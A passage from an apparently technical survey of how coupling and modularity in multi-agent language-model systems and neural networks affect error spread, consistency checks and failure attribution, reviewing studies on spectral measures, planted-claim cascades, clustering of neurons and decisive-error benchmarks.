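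The formula's treatment of hubs probably contributes to this failure. A hub has many incoming arrows, so the formula gives it a low forecast, but in the same experiments, changes to central agents had larger effects than changes to peripheral ones. Liu and colleagues suggest using the forecast as an easily computed baseline for spotting anomalies, but it leaves almost nine tenths of the variation unexplained, so many normal systems would look anomalous.

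### Three numbers from one matrix

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tried a more elaborate forecast that requires only the graph. Their starting point is a matrix *P*, in which each row divides one component's influence among the components it is linked to. In version A, the planner's row has ½ under the retriever and ½ under the writer. From this they calculate a matrix called the successor representation, which researchers in reinforcement learning developed to summarize where a process is likely to go next:

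*M* = *I* + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + γ³*P*³ + … = (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹

As in the propagation cost calculation, *I* represents each component's effect on itself, and higher powers cover longer routes. The discount γ, set at 0.9, gives longer routes less weight. In version A, the influence on the sender is 0.90 for the checker, 0.81 for the writer and 0.69 for the planner. Unlike the visibility matrix, *M* retains these differences.

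Parks and Alharthi reduce *M* to three numbers and match each with a kind of behaviour:

- The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales a pattern of changes while leaving its shape the same. A higher radius should mean that errors accumulate more.
- The spectral gap is the difference in size between the two largest eigenvalues. A larger gap should mean that agents reach agreement faster.
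- The condition number compares the most that *M* can stretch any pattern with the least. A higher number should mean that the system is more sensitive to an altered input.

They tested these predictions on a task in which agents update a record 12 times by fixed arithmetic rules. The record contains a number, a letter and a level. In the chain, a single agent makes each update. In the star, four agents propose an update and a judge decides. In the mesh, four agents make proposals, read one another's, revise their own and vote. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and each topology had 100 trials per condition.

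| Topology | Spectral radius | Total error | Spectral gap | Change in disagreement | Condition number | Shift after altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.00 | 2,094 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 9.95 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10.00 | 1,241 | 9.23 | −1.66 | 13.00 | 247 |
| Star | 10.00 | 1,184 | 9.00 | −3.44 | 28.61 | 444 |

Ranking the three topologies by condition number gave the correct order of sensitivity, but a random guess would do so one time in six. The order also depends on a difference of about 10 between the chain and the mesh, which is well within the margin of error because individual trials varied by nearly 200. The data therefore show that the star was the most sensitive but do not separate the other two. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that a rank correlation over three topologies has essentially no statistical power.

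The spectral gap correctly ranked the chain last for speed of convergence, but it ranked the mesh above the star, whose agents converged faster on average. Parks and Alharthi attribute this error to the judge, which forces a single answer at each step and is not included in the spectral gap calculation. The mesh results varied so much between trials that the mesh's true rank is uncertain.

The spectral radius predicted total error in the wrong direction. The chain had the lowest radius but by far the largest error, while the mesh and star had the same radius and similar errors. Parks and Alharthi explain that the spectral radius describes how an existing disturbance grows, whereas most of the error in this task came from new mistakes that agents made at each step. In the chain, every mistake passes to the next agent. When several agents answer the same question, their independent mistakes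 partly cancel. Averaging *k* independent answers divides the typical error by √*k*, so four agents should halve it. The chain's error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's, reasonably close to the predicted factor of 2.

This explanation is plausible, but the proposed correction does not work as written. It multiplies the spectral radius by a factor for averaging, which is 1 for the chain and 0.5 for the mesh. The corrected scores are 1 for the chain and 5 for the mesh, still in the wrong order. The averaging factor alone does better. A simpler possible explanation is that extra computation reduces errors regardless of how the agents communicate. Each update uses one call to the model in the chain, five in the star and eight in the mesh.

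Averaging also works only to the extent that agents make different mistakes. Parks and Alharthi extend their model to cover agents with shared errors, which are likely when all of them run on the same model. If the errors of four agents had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth. If the agents always made the same mistake, averaging would not reduce the error at all.

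In any system without loops, such as an ordinary pipeline, every eigenvalue of *M* is 1, so the spectral radius is always 1 and the gap is always 0. Only the condition number can distinguish one such system from another. The condition number is about 5 for version A and about 12 for version B, if each of version B's components divides its influence equally among the other four. But it also depends on size. As a chain grows longer, its condition number rises towards 19, while that of a growing mesh falls towards 10. The ranking in the experiment, where the chain scored below the mesh, would therefore reverse for a long enough chain.

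### Hubs, leaves and the start of a cascade

An agent's influence depends on its position in the network as well as the network's overall shape. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in teams of agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In two frameworks with a star topology, a claim that began at the hub reached the whole team. A claim that began at a leaf, an agent connected only to the hub, usually stayed with a small minority because it could spread only if the hub adopted it.

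They explain the difference with eigenvector centrality, which gives a component a high score if its neighbours also have high scores. In a star, the hub scores highest, whereas *ValueFlow*'s formula lowers a hub's forecast for every message it receives. For a star, an auditor can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which component to watch, depending on whether they count each component's incoming arrows or measure its centrality.

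Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for an error to grow initially. It grows if the probability that one agent adopts it from another, multiplied by the spectral radius of the graph, exceeds the rate at which agents abandon it. The spectral radius here is calculated from the graph's table of arrows, not from *M*. It is 0 for version A, which has no loops, and 4 for version B. The condition would never predict growth in version A, although a mistake by the planner can reach every other component once. In their experiments with chains, the planted claim moved from agent to agent in sequence. The condition is better suited to systems where agents exchange messages repeatedly, so that a claim can return to where it started and gain support.

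### Enough links to be right, few enough to contain errors

Links between agents can spread errors, but agents also use them to compare answers and correct mistakes, so removing links to limit the spread can make errors harder to correct. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, treat containing and correcting errors as opposing requirements and calculate when a network can satisfy both.

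To model accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and that all the answers are independent. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90% of the time. The accuracy target therefore sets a minimum number of links.

For containment, they borrow a threshold from the study of epidemics. If every agent has *k* neighbours, the average number of new agents that one misled agent goes on to mislead is

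R = q × τ × *k*

where τ is the exposure that each link provides and q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the false claim instead of rejecting it. An error tends to die out early if R is below 1. This sets a maximum number of links.

With 32 agents and a τ of 0.12, q determines which networks meet both requirements. If agents adopt one false claim in six, even a fully connected network keeps R below 1, so only the accuracy requirement limits the design. If they adopt one in three, *k* has to be between 16 and 24. If they adopt two in three, R is already 1.28 at the minimum of 16 neighbours, so no network meets both.

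The maximum disappears if each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours. Adding a neighbour then weakens every existing link, and R no longer depends on the number of links. Niu and colleagues simulated cascades with random variation and found that the chance of a large outbreak still changed somewhat with the number of links, even though R did not. Anyone who compares the coupling of two agent systems by counting channels therefore needs to know whether agents with more channels send more in total or less through each one.

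A small experiment with six copies of the model Grok 4.3 shows the simpler case, in which every link carries a full message. In each of 36 fictional tasks, the researchers planted a false claim in one agent.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled directly, on average | Share of exposed neighbours misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | one third |
| 4 | 1.33 | one third |
| 5 | 1.67 | one third |

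Adding links misled more agents only because more of them saw the claim. In 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. It misled 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33% in both denser networks, so the extra links in the densest network did not increase the share misled.

The constant share of one third resulted from the design. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own information and for its neighbours' reports, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the higher figure. Two of the six agents had information less reliable than a neighbour's report, so only those two could be misled. Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents adopt errors in ordinary work.

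They also cite an intervention study by Shen and colleagues, who replaced one agent's output with a correct or incorrect answer and measured the effect on the final decision. Moderately sparse networks limited the spread of errors while still passing on useful information. This agrees with the idea of an intermediate range, but the range will depend on how often agents are right and how critically they read one another's messages.

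### Do coordination measures predict performance?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of agent architectures in this area. Its current version covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, on tasks from financial analysis to software repair. It compares five architectures: a single agent; independent agents whose answers are simply joined together at the end; agents under a central orchestrator; agents that debate as equals; and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between agents.

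The researchers calculated five measures of coordination:

- overhead, the extra turns that a team takes compared with a single agent
- message density, the number of messages per turn
- redundancy, the similarity of the agents' outputs
- efficiency, the success rate relative to the number of turns
- error amplification, an estimate from the traces of how coordination failures compound

None of the five significantly predicted success on its own once the regression included the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and how well a single agent does the task. Capability, the number of tools and single-agent performance did predict success.

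Efficiency interacted significantly with the number of tools, redundancy with the number of agents, and error amplification with single-agent performance. The first interaction was the strongest. Kim and colleagues interpret it as a sign that inefficient coordination does more damage when a task involves many tools. However, its coefficient is negative, so other things equal, efficiency becomes less valuable as the number of tools rises, which is difficult to reconcile with their interpretation.

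The interactions are also fragile, and no coordination term survived both corrections applied to the results. The interaction between efficiency and tools was the only one to survive a correction for testing many predictors at once, and only the interaction between error amplification and single-agent performance survived a separate correction for having just six benchmarks.

The five coordination measures added little predictive power. A model with only capability, tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation across held-out configurations. Adding the measures raised this to 36.3%, and the full model with interactions reached 37.3%. The full model was more useful for choosing between architectures, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But the researchers gave each measure a single value per architecture and used it for all six benchmarks,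 so the regression can't reliably separate the effect of message density, for example, from other differences between a debate and an orchestrated team.

Error amplification differed sharply between architectures. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to checking, since an orchestrator can compare results and catch a mistake before it enters the final answer, while independent agents cannot correct one another.

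Independent agents had an average success rate of 37.0%, compared with 46.3% under an orchestrator and 46.6% for a single agent, so the factor of 17 does not mean they failed 17 times as often. Measured as a ratio of failure rates, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The large factors describe what happens within the traces, much of which never changes whether the task succeeds.

The comparison is still a problem for any simple link between coupling and error. Independent agents exchange no messages, so counting the channels between them would give the lowest possible coupling, yet they had the highest amplification. Similarly, if an engineer removed the checker from version A and connected the writer directly to the sender, the system would have fewer dependences, but every mistake in a draft would reach the customer.

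### How far an error spreads and how hard it is to trace

These experiments measure where errors go and how much they change the result. They do not measure how hard it is for an auditor to establish what happened, and that can be easy even when an error spreads widely. In the opinion-writing pipeline, the planted value survived almost intact to the final piece, but it was also obvious in the outline. Someone who read the three texts in order would see that the slant was there before the drafter began.

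An error that does not spread can be much harder to explain. Suppose version A's sender mails one reply to the wrong address. No other component uses the sender's output, so its influence on them is zero. If the system logs neither the address nor its source, the auditor may never find out why the reply went there.

Records can change how the spread of a false claim affects auditability. Xie and colleagues propose a defence that breaks messages into individual claims and stores where each one came from and which other claims support or contradict it. Auditors can apply the same method to old message logs to look for the agent that introduced a false claim. With such a record, every agent that repeats the claim gives the auditor another place to start. Without one, spread may make the search harder, because agents rephrase a claim as they pass it on and later versions may no longer resemble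 the original.

Spread bears more directly on another part of an audit, finding out how much damage an error did. Once an investigator knows that the planner used the wrong refund rule, the company still has to identify every customer affected. In version A, that means checking the letters for which the planner used the wrong rule. In version B, another component may have copied that rule into the notepad, so the company would also have to check later letters for which the planner had the right rule.

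## Modularity: when a system can be checked part by part

Finding a fault is easier when the investigator can set most of the system aside, which is possible if the components form groups that barely affect one another. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, note that the term has no universally agreed definition. Some researchers mean that the groups interact little, while others mean that each group has its own job or that engineers can reuse it elsewhere. Checking a system part by part requires groups that interact little and do something an auditor can state and test, but graph measures cover only the interaction.

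### Scoring a division into groups

The usual score is Q, which the network scientists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed in the early 2000s. It takes the share of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the share to expect if someone rewired the system at random while keeping each component's number of links:

Q = sum over all groups of [*L* ÷ *m* − (*d* ÷ 2*m*)²]

Here *m* is the number of links in the system, *L* is the number of links inside the group, and *d* is the number of link ends at the group's components. Every link has two ends, so the system has 2*m* link ends.

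Suppose six components form two triangles, and a single link joins the triangles. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 links and has 7 of the 14 link ends:

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

With three links between the triangles, the system has 9 links, and each triangle has 9 of the 18 ends:

Q = 2 × [3/9 − (9/18)²] = 0.17

A larger share of the links now runs between the triangles, though nothing inside them has changed. Propagation cost would not reflect this change if influence can travel both ways along a link, because every component can then reach every other in both systems, and both score 1.00.

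The normalized cut divides the number of links leaving each group by the number of link ends in that group, then adds the results. A low score means the groups are well separated. The triangles score 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29 with one link between them and 3/9 + 3/9 = 0.67 with three. The table also includes the two versions of the letter-answering system, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

| System | Groups | Q | Normalized cut |
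|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles with one link between them | The two triangles | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Triangles with three links between them | The two triangles | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Version A | Planner, retriever and writer; checker and sender | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Version B | Same as version A | −0.12 | 1.25 |

No other division of version A has a higher Q, and this one makes sense because one group drafts the reply and the other approves and mails it. In version B, where the notepad links every pair of components, no division scores above zero, the score for leaving all five in one group.

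Both measures score a division that someone has already proposed. To score a system as a whole, analysts search for its best division. An exact search takes too long for large systems, so they use approximate methods that can miss the best division.

### Looking for modules in trained networks

Training might divide an ordinary neural network into groups of neurons, even if nobody designed it that way. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such groups in image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated each neuron as a point and the size of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. They then used an algorithm to divide each network into 12 clusters with the lowest normalized cut it could find.

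If links ignored the boundaries between 12 equal clusters, each cluster would send 11/12 of its link strength outside, and the normalized cut would be 11. Simple networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Most scored lower afterwards, so training made them more clusterable.

That comparison is weak evidence of organization, because a network with a few strong weights and many weak ones will have some clusters even if its weights are randomly placed. Filan and colleagues therefore also compared a trained network with 50 copies in which the weights were shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, typically had a lower normalized cut than their shuffled copies. All six of the large, publicly available image classifiers in the study did too. Mid-sized networks usually did not, unless they were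 trained with both dropout and pruning, which removes weak connections.

To test whether clusters reflect separate work, the researchers trained networks on pairs of small images placed side by side. In one task, both images showed the same digit and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits could differ, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do the addition task by processing each image separately and then combining the results. Compared with networks trained on naming, those trained on addition differed more from their shuffled copies, but their normalized cuts were no lower.

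*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested the clusters' functions more directly. The researchers found clusters both from the weights and from correlations between the neurons' activity. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. A piece was important if the network performed worse without it, and coherent if its neurons responded to the same features of an image.

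More clusters ranked high in importance than chance would explain, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. Clusters were reliably more coherent than random groups in visual features, but not in the class of the image. An auditor could therefore use clustering to shortlist groups of neurons to examine, but could not assume that each group handles a recognizable category. Hod and colleagues chose these automated tests because asking people to interpret every cluster would not scale. Their results don't show whether a person could understand what a cluster does.

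### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training produces only weak modules, developers can try to train for stronger ones. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, assigned each neuron a position in space and penalized long connections during training, so that neurons that work together would end up near each other. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning and adds methods for finding the modules and describing what they do.

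Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether training networks to be modular makes them easier to interpret. They define clusterability as the share of total squared weight that lies inside groups. The best division of an ordinary image classifier into two groups scored only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for a random division. They then compared normally trained networks with networks trained with an added reward for clusterability, usually with four groups.

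In an image classifier trained for modularity, one group could recognize trucks by itself, and the network mostly failed on trucks without it. However, arbitrary groups in an ordinary classifier also specialized in certain classes. In a small version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialized with either modular or ordinary training, and the modular model performed worse. The modular version of GPT-2, an older language model, failed on 80% of test samples when only one group in a layer was active. The ordinary version did much better, so removing links between groups had not made each group more self-sufficient.

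The one clear benefit was that modular classifiers used smaller circuits. For each class of image, the researchers removed every connection that made no difference to the result and counted the parameters (adjustable numbers) that remained. Ordinary classifiers needed 61.25% more on average than modular ones. The reward for clusterability penalizes only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so the links it removes are unlikely to explain the difference on their own. A smaller circuit gives an investigator less to search, although it may still be hard to understand. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected.

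Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, obtained more specialized groups by making them compete. They divided one layer of an image classifier into four groups and, for each image, kept only the group with the strongest response active. Training rewarded a clear winner for each image and even use of the groups over many images. It did not use the image labels to choose the winner. They then measured how much information the winning group's identity gave about the image's class, which is at most 2 bits with four groups.

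| Training method | Accuracy over 100 classes | Information about the class, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.05 |
| Penalty on links between groups | 57.7% | 0.07 |
| Competition between groups | 57.8% | 0.94 |

Competition also sent related classes, such as different breeds of dog, to the same group about three times as often as chance would. Its results in the removal tests were weaker. When the researchers removed a group, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others. That 11.0-point gap is hardly larger than the 10.6 points in an ordinary network and about half the gap in the network with the link penalty. But competition produced the largest gap in a later layer, and it spread the classes more evenly over the groups.

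In another experiment, which matters more for auditing, they kept the reward for competition but left all four groups active during training. The groups still became associated with particular classes, but they did not work reliably when only the winner was active, because each had learned to depend on the others. An auditor could therefore label every group correctly and still get misleading results from testing one alone.

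Neither study had people try to explain or audit a network. The 2026 experiments modularized at most three layers of fairly small networks, and Rossigneux and Haroun say this is not enough to claim that a whole network computes in modules.

### Groups in the graph and groups with a job

In a graph, a module is a set of components with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest. A functional module is a set of components that together do an identifiable job. The two kinds of module often coincide in engineered systems because engineers give related work to components that communicate closely. No engineer assigns work to the components of a neural network in this way, and Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) show in *Clustering units in neural networks* that even "doing the same job" has more than one meaning.

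Two neurons have upstream similarity if they respond similarly to the input, and downstream similarity if changing them affects the output similarly. The same distinction applies to larger components. Suppose the letter-answering system's retriever and a fraud detector both react to the date of purchase, but the retriever's result affects the wording of the reply, while the detector's affects whether the company pays. Grouping components by upstream similarity would put these two together, while grouping by downstream similarity would separate them. An auditor can use upstream groups to find which components handle purchase dates, but needs downstream groups to find what could have caused a wrong payment.

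Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. In each layer, they calculated the similarity of every pair of neurons by eight methods, four upstream and four downstream, and used Q to find the best groups for each method. Groups from different upstream methods usually agreed well, as did groups from different downstream methods, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common. The researchers had expected all eight methods to give broadly consistent results. Part of the split between upstream and downstream groups was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

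Dropout raised Q more than any other training technique the researchers tried. This also surprised them, because they had expected dropout to spread each function over many neurons. Instead, it made neurons near-copies of one another. These copies form clusters, which raise Q even though the network has not divided its work into simpler jobs. This may also explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in the study by Filan and colleagues.

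Having few links between groups does not guarantee that they do separate jobs either. Lange and colleagues cite experiments by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman in which modules with extremely sparse connections did not always process separate information. Conversely, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that modules can appear after a rotation of a network's internal representation, which replaces individual neurons with combinations of them. A low modularity score for individual neurons may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong components.

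Researchers can test whether a proposed group of components does a job by removing it. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) applies this test to groups of attention heads. Heads that become focused on the same inputs may be working together, but they may also share a common influence and contribute little to the output. Xu grouped heads by this shared activity and then switched off one group. In two language models with about a billion parameters each, this did more damage than switching off random heads. In a third model, which sends each token to a few of its many expert sub-networks, a statistical test also supported the proposed group, but switching it off improved the model's predictions.

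The positive results call for some caution because each comparison used only five random sets of heads, and in one of the four successful tests the model gave the right answer just 1% of the time before Xu removed anything. Clustering does better when researchers know a model's circuits in advance. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used it to recover the known circuits of synthetic models. An auditor of a real model lacks this knowledge and would have to run removal tests on each proposed group.

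### Checks that pass separately and fail together

Even if an auditor finds groups with distinct jobs and confirms that each one works, the system can still be wrong. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), a paper for workshops at the machine learning conference ICML, shows when this can happen in systems whose components estimate probabilities.

Suppose two specialists advise the letter-answering system about the kettle. One reads the warranty and gives a probability of 0.7 that it covers the fault. The other reads the list of exclusions and gives a probability of 0.6 that the warranty does not cover it. Each specialist passes a separate check because each answer is a valid probability. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, and they add up to 1.3. If the system pays a refund whenever coverage is more likely than not, and writes a refusal whenever exclusion is more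 likely than not, it will send the customer both.

The compositional residual measures how far a set of combined answers is from the nearest set that satisfies all the rules. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.55 and 0.45, so each answer has to move by 0.15:

residual = √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21

Kotawala calculates the residual after correcting each component's answers to satisfy that component's own rules. Whatever distance remains must come from combining them.

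Separate checks are enough when every pair of answers that passes them is also acceptable as a pair. This can be shown on a graph with the first specialist's answer on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Each answer can be anything from 0 to 1, so the pairs that pass separate checks fill a square. The rule that the answers add up to 1 allows only the points on one diagonal of that square, so separate checks are not enough. If the second specialist instead estimated the probability that the customer's address is correct, every point in the square would be acceptable and the residual would always be zero.

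Kotawala's theorem extends this to any number of components, provided that each answer in the final set comes from exactly one component. Checking each component separately guarantees a consistent whole if and only if the rules for the whole allow every combination of answers that the components' own rules allow. Mathematically, the set of acceptable joint answers must be the Cartesian product of the components' sets of acceptable answers.

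The proof is short in both directions. If every combination is acceptable, correct parts can never form an unacceptable whole. If some combination is unacceptable, components that each produce their share of it will all pass while the whole fails. The theorem does not establish how often this will happen. For example, the two specialists would have been consistent if they had answered 0.7 and 0.3.

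The problem disappears if every component answers all the questions consistently and the system averages the results. If one specialist gave 0.7 for coverage and 0.3 for exclusion, and the other gave 0.4 and 0.6, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.45. But this requires more answers and gives up the division of labour that specialists were meant to provide.

### How often the answers conflict

Kotawala measured the residual in 1,876 cases built from sets of logically related forecasting questions. In each case, every question was randomly assigned to one of four language models. Each model's own answers were consistent before they were mixed.

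| Relation between the questions | Cases with a positive residual |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes must occur | 94% |
| One outcome is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One outcome occurs if either of two others does | 43% |
| One outcome occurs only if two others both do | 33% |

In one example, four specialists each estimated the chance that a particular sector would produce the largest US stock market launch by an AI startup in 2026. The sectors covered every possibility, but the estimates added up to 2.50.

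Replacing the four models with stronger ones reduced the average residual for the first kind of question from 0.118 to 0.072. The residual was still positive in 97.8% of those cases, though many of the conflicts were small and only 43% exceeded 0.05. Differences of opinion between models caused only part of the residual, since 22% to 60% of it remained when all the answers came from separate runs of the same model.

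These figures come mostly from simulations with random assignment, so they do not show how often deployed agents contradict themselves. When a language model chose the specialists for 20 sets of questions, the average residual was roughly half that of random assignment, but all 20 sets still had a residual.

A system can remove the residual by replacing its answers with the nearest consistent ones, which takes about a millisecond. The new answers are consistent but not necessarily true. If the warranty had expired, the system would still lean toward paying after 0.7 was changed to 0.55. An auditor would also want the log to keep the original answers, because 0.55 and 0.45 don't show that the specialists disagreed.

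Kotawala also proposes using the residual as an alarm. In a test on resolved bets, a threshold of about 0.15 flagged a quarter of the bets and caught 91% of those where inconsistency cost the most. Some of this success follows from the definition of cost, which is the difference between betting on the original answers and betting on the corrected ones. If the residual is zero, the original and corrected answers are identical, so the cost must also be zero.

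### Why weak links are not enough

The warranty specialists do not exchange messages. A dependence graph has no arrow between them, and removing one would not change the other's answer. Measures based on links or channel counts would therefore treat them as independent, even though their questions are related in meaning and their answers can contradict each other.

Adding a connection between specialists makes them more coupled, but it can also make their separate answers fit together better. For 20 sets of questions, Kotawala showed each specialist the other possible outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' earlier answers. The average residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298, and the residual improved in 16 of the 20 sets. Because the specialists received the rule and the answers at the same time, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

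The whole result can also depend on what a single link carries. Suppose the booking agent from the earlier example belongs to one triangle of components, the billing agent belongs to the other, and the only link between the triangles carries a date. Q is 0.36, the better of the two scores for the triangles. Each triangle uses one date order consistently and passes all its own tests, but a run fails whenever the two orders differ.

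Simon's argument for nearly decomposable systems does not cover this case because it requires the interactions between groups to have weak effects. Q and the normalized cut reflect only the number of links or the strengths the analyst assigns to them. To rely on separate checks, an auditor would have to show, by intervention or from the design, that what passes along the few remaining links has little effect.

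Small errors can add up as well. Suppose ten specialists each estimate the probability of one of ten outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. The correct probability is 0.10 for each outcome, but every specialist answers 0.12. An auditor who tolerates errors of 0.02 would pass all ten, although their answers add up to 1.20. The residual is only 0.06, so an alarm set at 0.15 would also miss the problem.

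Modularity does leave fewer places where an auditor has to look for conflicts that arise from messages. With one link between the triangles, one check that both sides use the same date order would catch the fault, while three links might require three such checks. The warranty specialists have no link to inspect, so someone has to write down the rule that their answers must add up to 1. Kotawala's method also starts from a list of such rules. Engineers can often write this list when components return answers in fixed fields, but Kotawala leaves open how to recover the rules from agents' conversations in ordinary prose.

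## Does coupling make failures harder to attribute?

The warranty specialists' contradictory answers at least break a rule that someone can write down. But when components work on one another's output, an auditor may find several errors in a single failed run and have no obvious way to tell how much each component contributed to the failure.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in an image captioning system with three trained components that work in sequence. A visual detector lists and scores words for what the image seems to contain. A language model, which never receives the image, combines the words into 500 candidate sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the image and selects one.

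One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker selected that sentence despite the low score. All three components contributed to the mistake, and nobody can separate their contributions from the run alone.

Correcting a component's mistake can even make the final result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". When the researchers corrected the list, the caption became less accurate, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. An auditor who judged the detector's mistake by how correcting it affected the caption would conclude that the mistake had been useful.

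Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the correction back into the running image-captioning system, and had workers rate the new caption. Before any corrections, 57.8% of 1,000 images had a satisfactory caption. Corrections to the reranker improved the system by 27%, to the detector by 18%, and to the language model by 3%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

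The same method can detect entanglement. Two components are entangled if correcting either one alone changes nothing but correcting both improves the caption. Testing every combination of corrections takes 7 experiments for three components, 31 for five and more than a million for twenty. The method also requires a system without loops, so it would work on version A of the letter-answering system but not on version B, where the notepad lets every component affect every other.

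Coupling can also skew the blame that an auditor calculates from statistics. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) test pipelines made of several neural networks, including one that inspects railway images. They distort the input, for example with artificial fog, and check whether each component's output stays consistent. In simplified form, a component's share of the blame is the number of system failures in which its output was inconsistent, divided by the sum of these counts across all components.

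Suppose a detector deviates in 90 of 100 failures, and a classifier that reads the signs it finds deviates in 60. The detector gets 60% of the blame and the classifier 40%, even if the classifier went wrong only because the detector had cropped the signs badly. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their statistics assume independence, which may not hold in tightly coupled systems. They did not test how much the results worsen as coupling increases.

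### Defining the decisive error

Research on failed agent runs usually looks for one decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it by a counterfactual, a comparison with what would otherwise have happened:

decisive error = the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success

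After the imagined correction, the remaining steps run again. Suppose version A's retriever fetches expired warranty terms, the writer summarizes them accurately, and the checker approves the draft. If the retriever had fetched the current terms, the reply would have been right, so the retriever's step is the decisive error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the step at which it becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to check the work and could still have caught the mistake, the blame falls on the step where it failed to do so. In version A, the checker receives only the draft and cannot tell that the terms have expired, so the retriever is still responsible. In version B, the retriever may have copied the terms and their expiry date into the notepad. The checker could then have caught the mistake, so the blame moves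 there even though the retriever did exactly the same thing.

Adding a channel can therefore change which attribution is correct, as well as how hard it is to find. Comparing attribution in two systems requires applying the same definition to both, and even then the auditors may be looking for different kinds of error.

Under the first definition, a run can also have no decisive error. Suppose the retriever fetches expired terms and the writer separately misreads the date of purchase, and either mistake alone would produce the wrong refund. Correcting only one of them would still leave the refund wrong.

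*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Its method corrects the steps in order, from first to last, and credits each with the improvement it adds. In the example, correcting the retriever changes nothing and then correcting the writer fixes the failure, so the writer gets all the blame. If the method worked from last to first, the retriever would get all the blame. The two mistakes are equally necessary to explain the failure, so the blame depends only on the order in which the method corrects them.

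One of their real cases has a similar structure. Three agents had to find a missing character in a small program, and after 15 steps they answered "k" when the correct character was a backtick. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9 without checking them, and at step 12 an assistant invented a solution based on them. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12. According to Wang and colleagues, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not been enough.

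### The first benchmark and its labels

Who&When (2025) was the first benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failed run. Experts labelled 184 failures on tasks such as browsing the web and answering questions that require several steps of reasoning. Of these, 126 came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 58 from hand-designed systems such as Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team.

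Early methods did badly on the hand-designed systems. According to figures that Liao and colleagues collected, a language model that received the whole trace at once identified the correct step in about 5% of runs, compared with about 4% for random guessing. This is partly because the traces are long, averaging 51.6 steps compared with 8.7 for the CaptainAgent traces. Wang and colleagues cite step accuracy of around 15% for traces of 10 steps and almost zero for traces of nearly 100.

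Length could mislead a study of coupling here as size does in software, because agents that exchange more messages produce longer traces.

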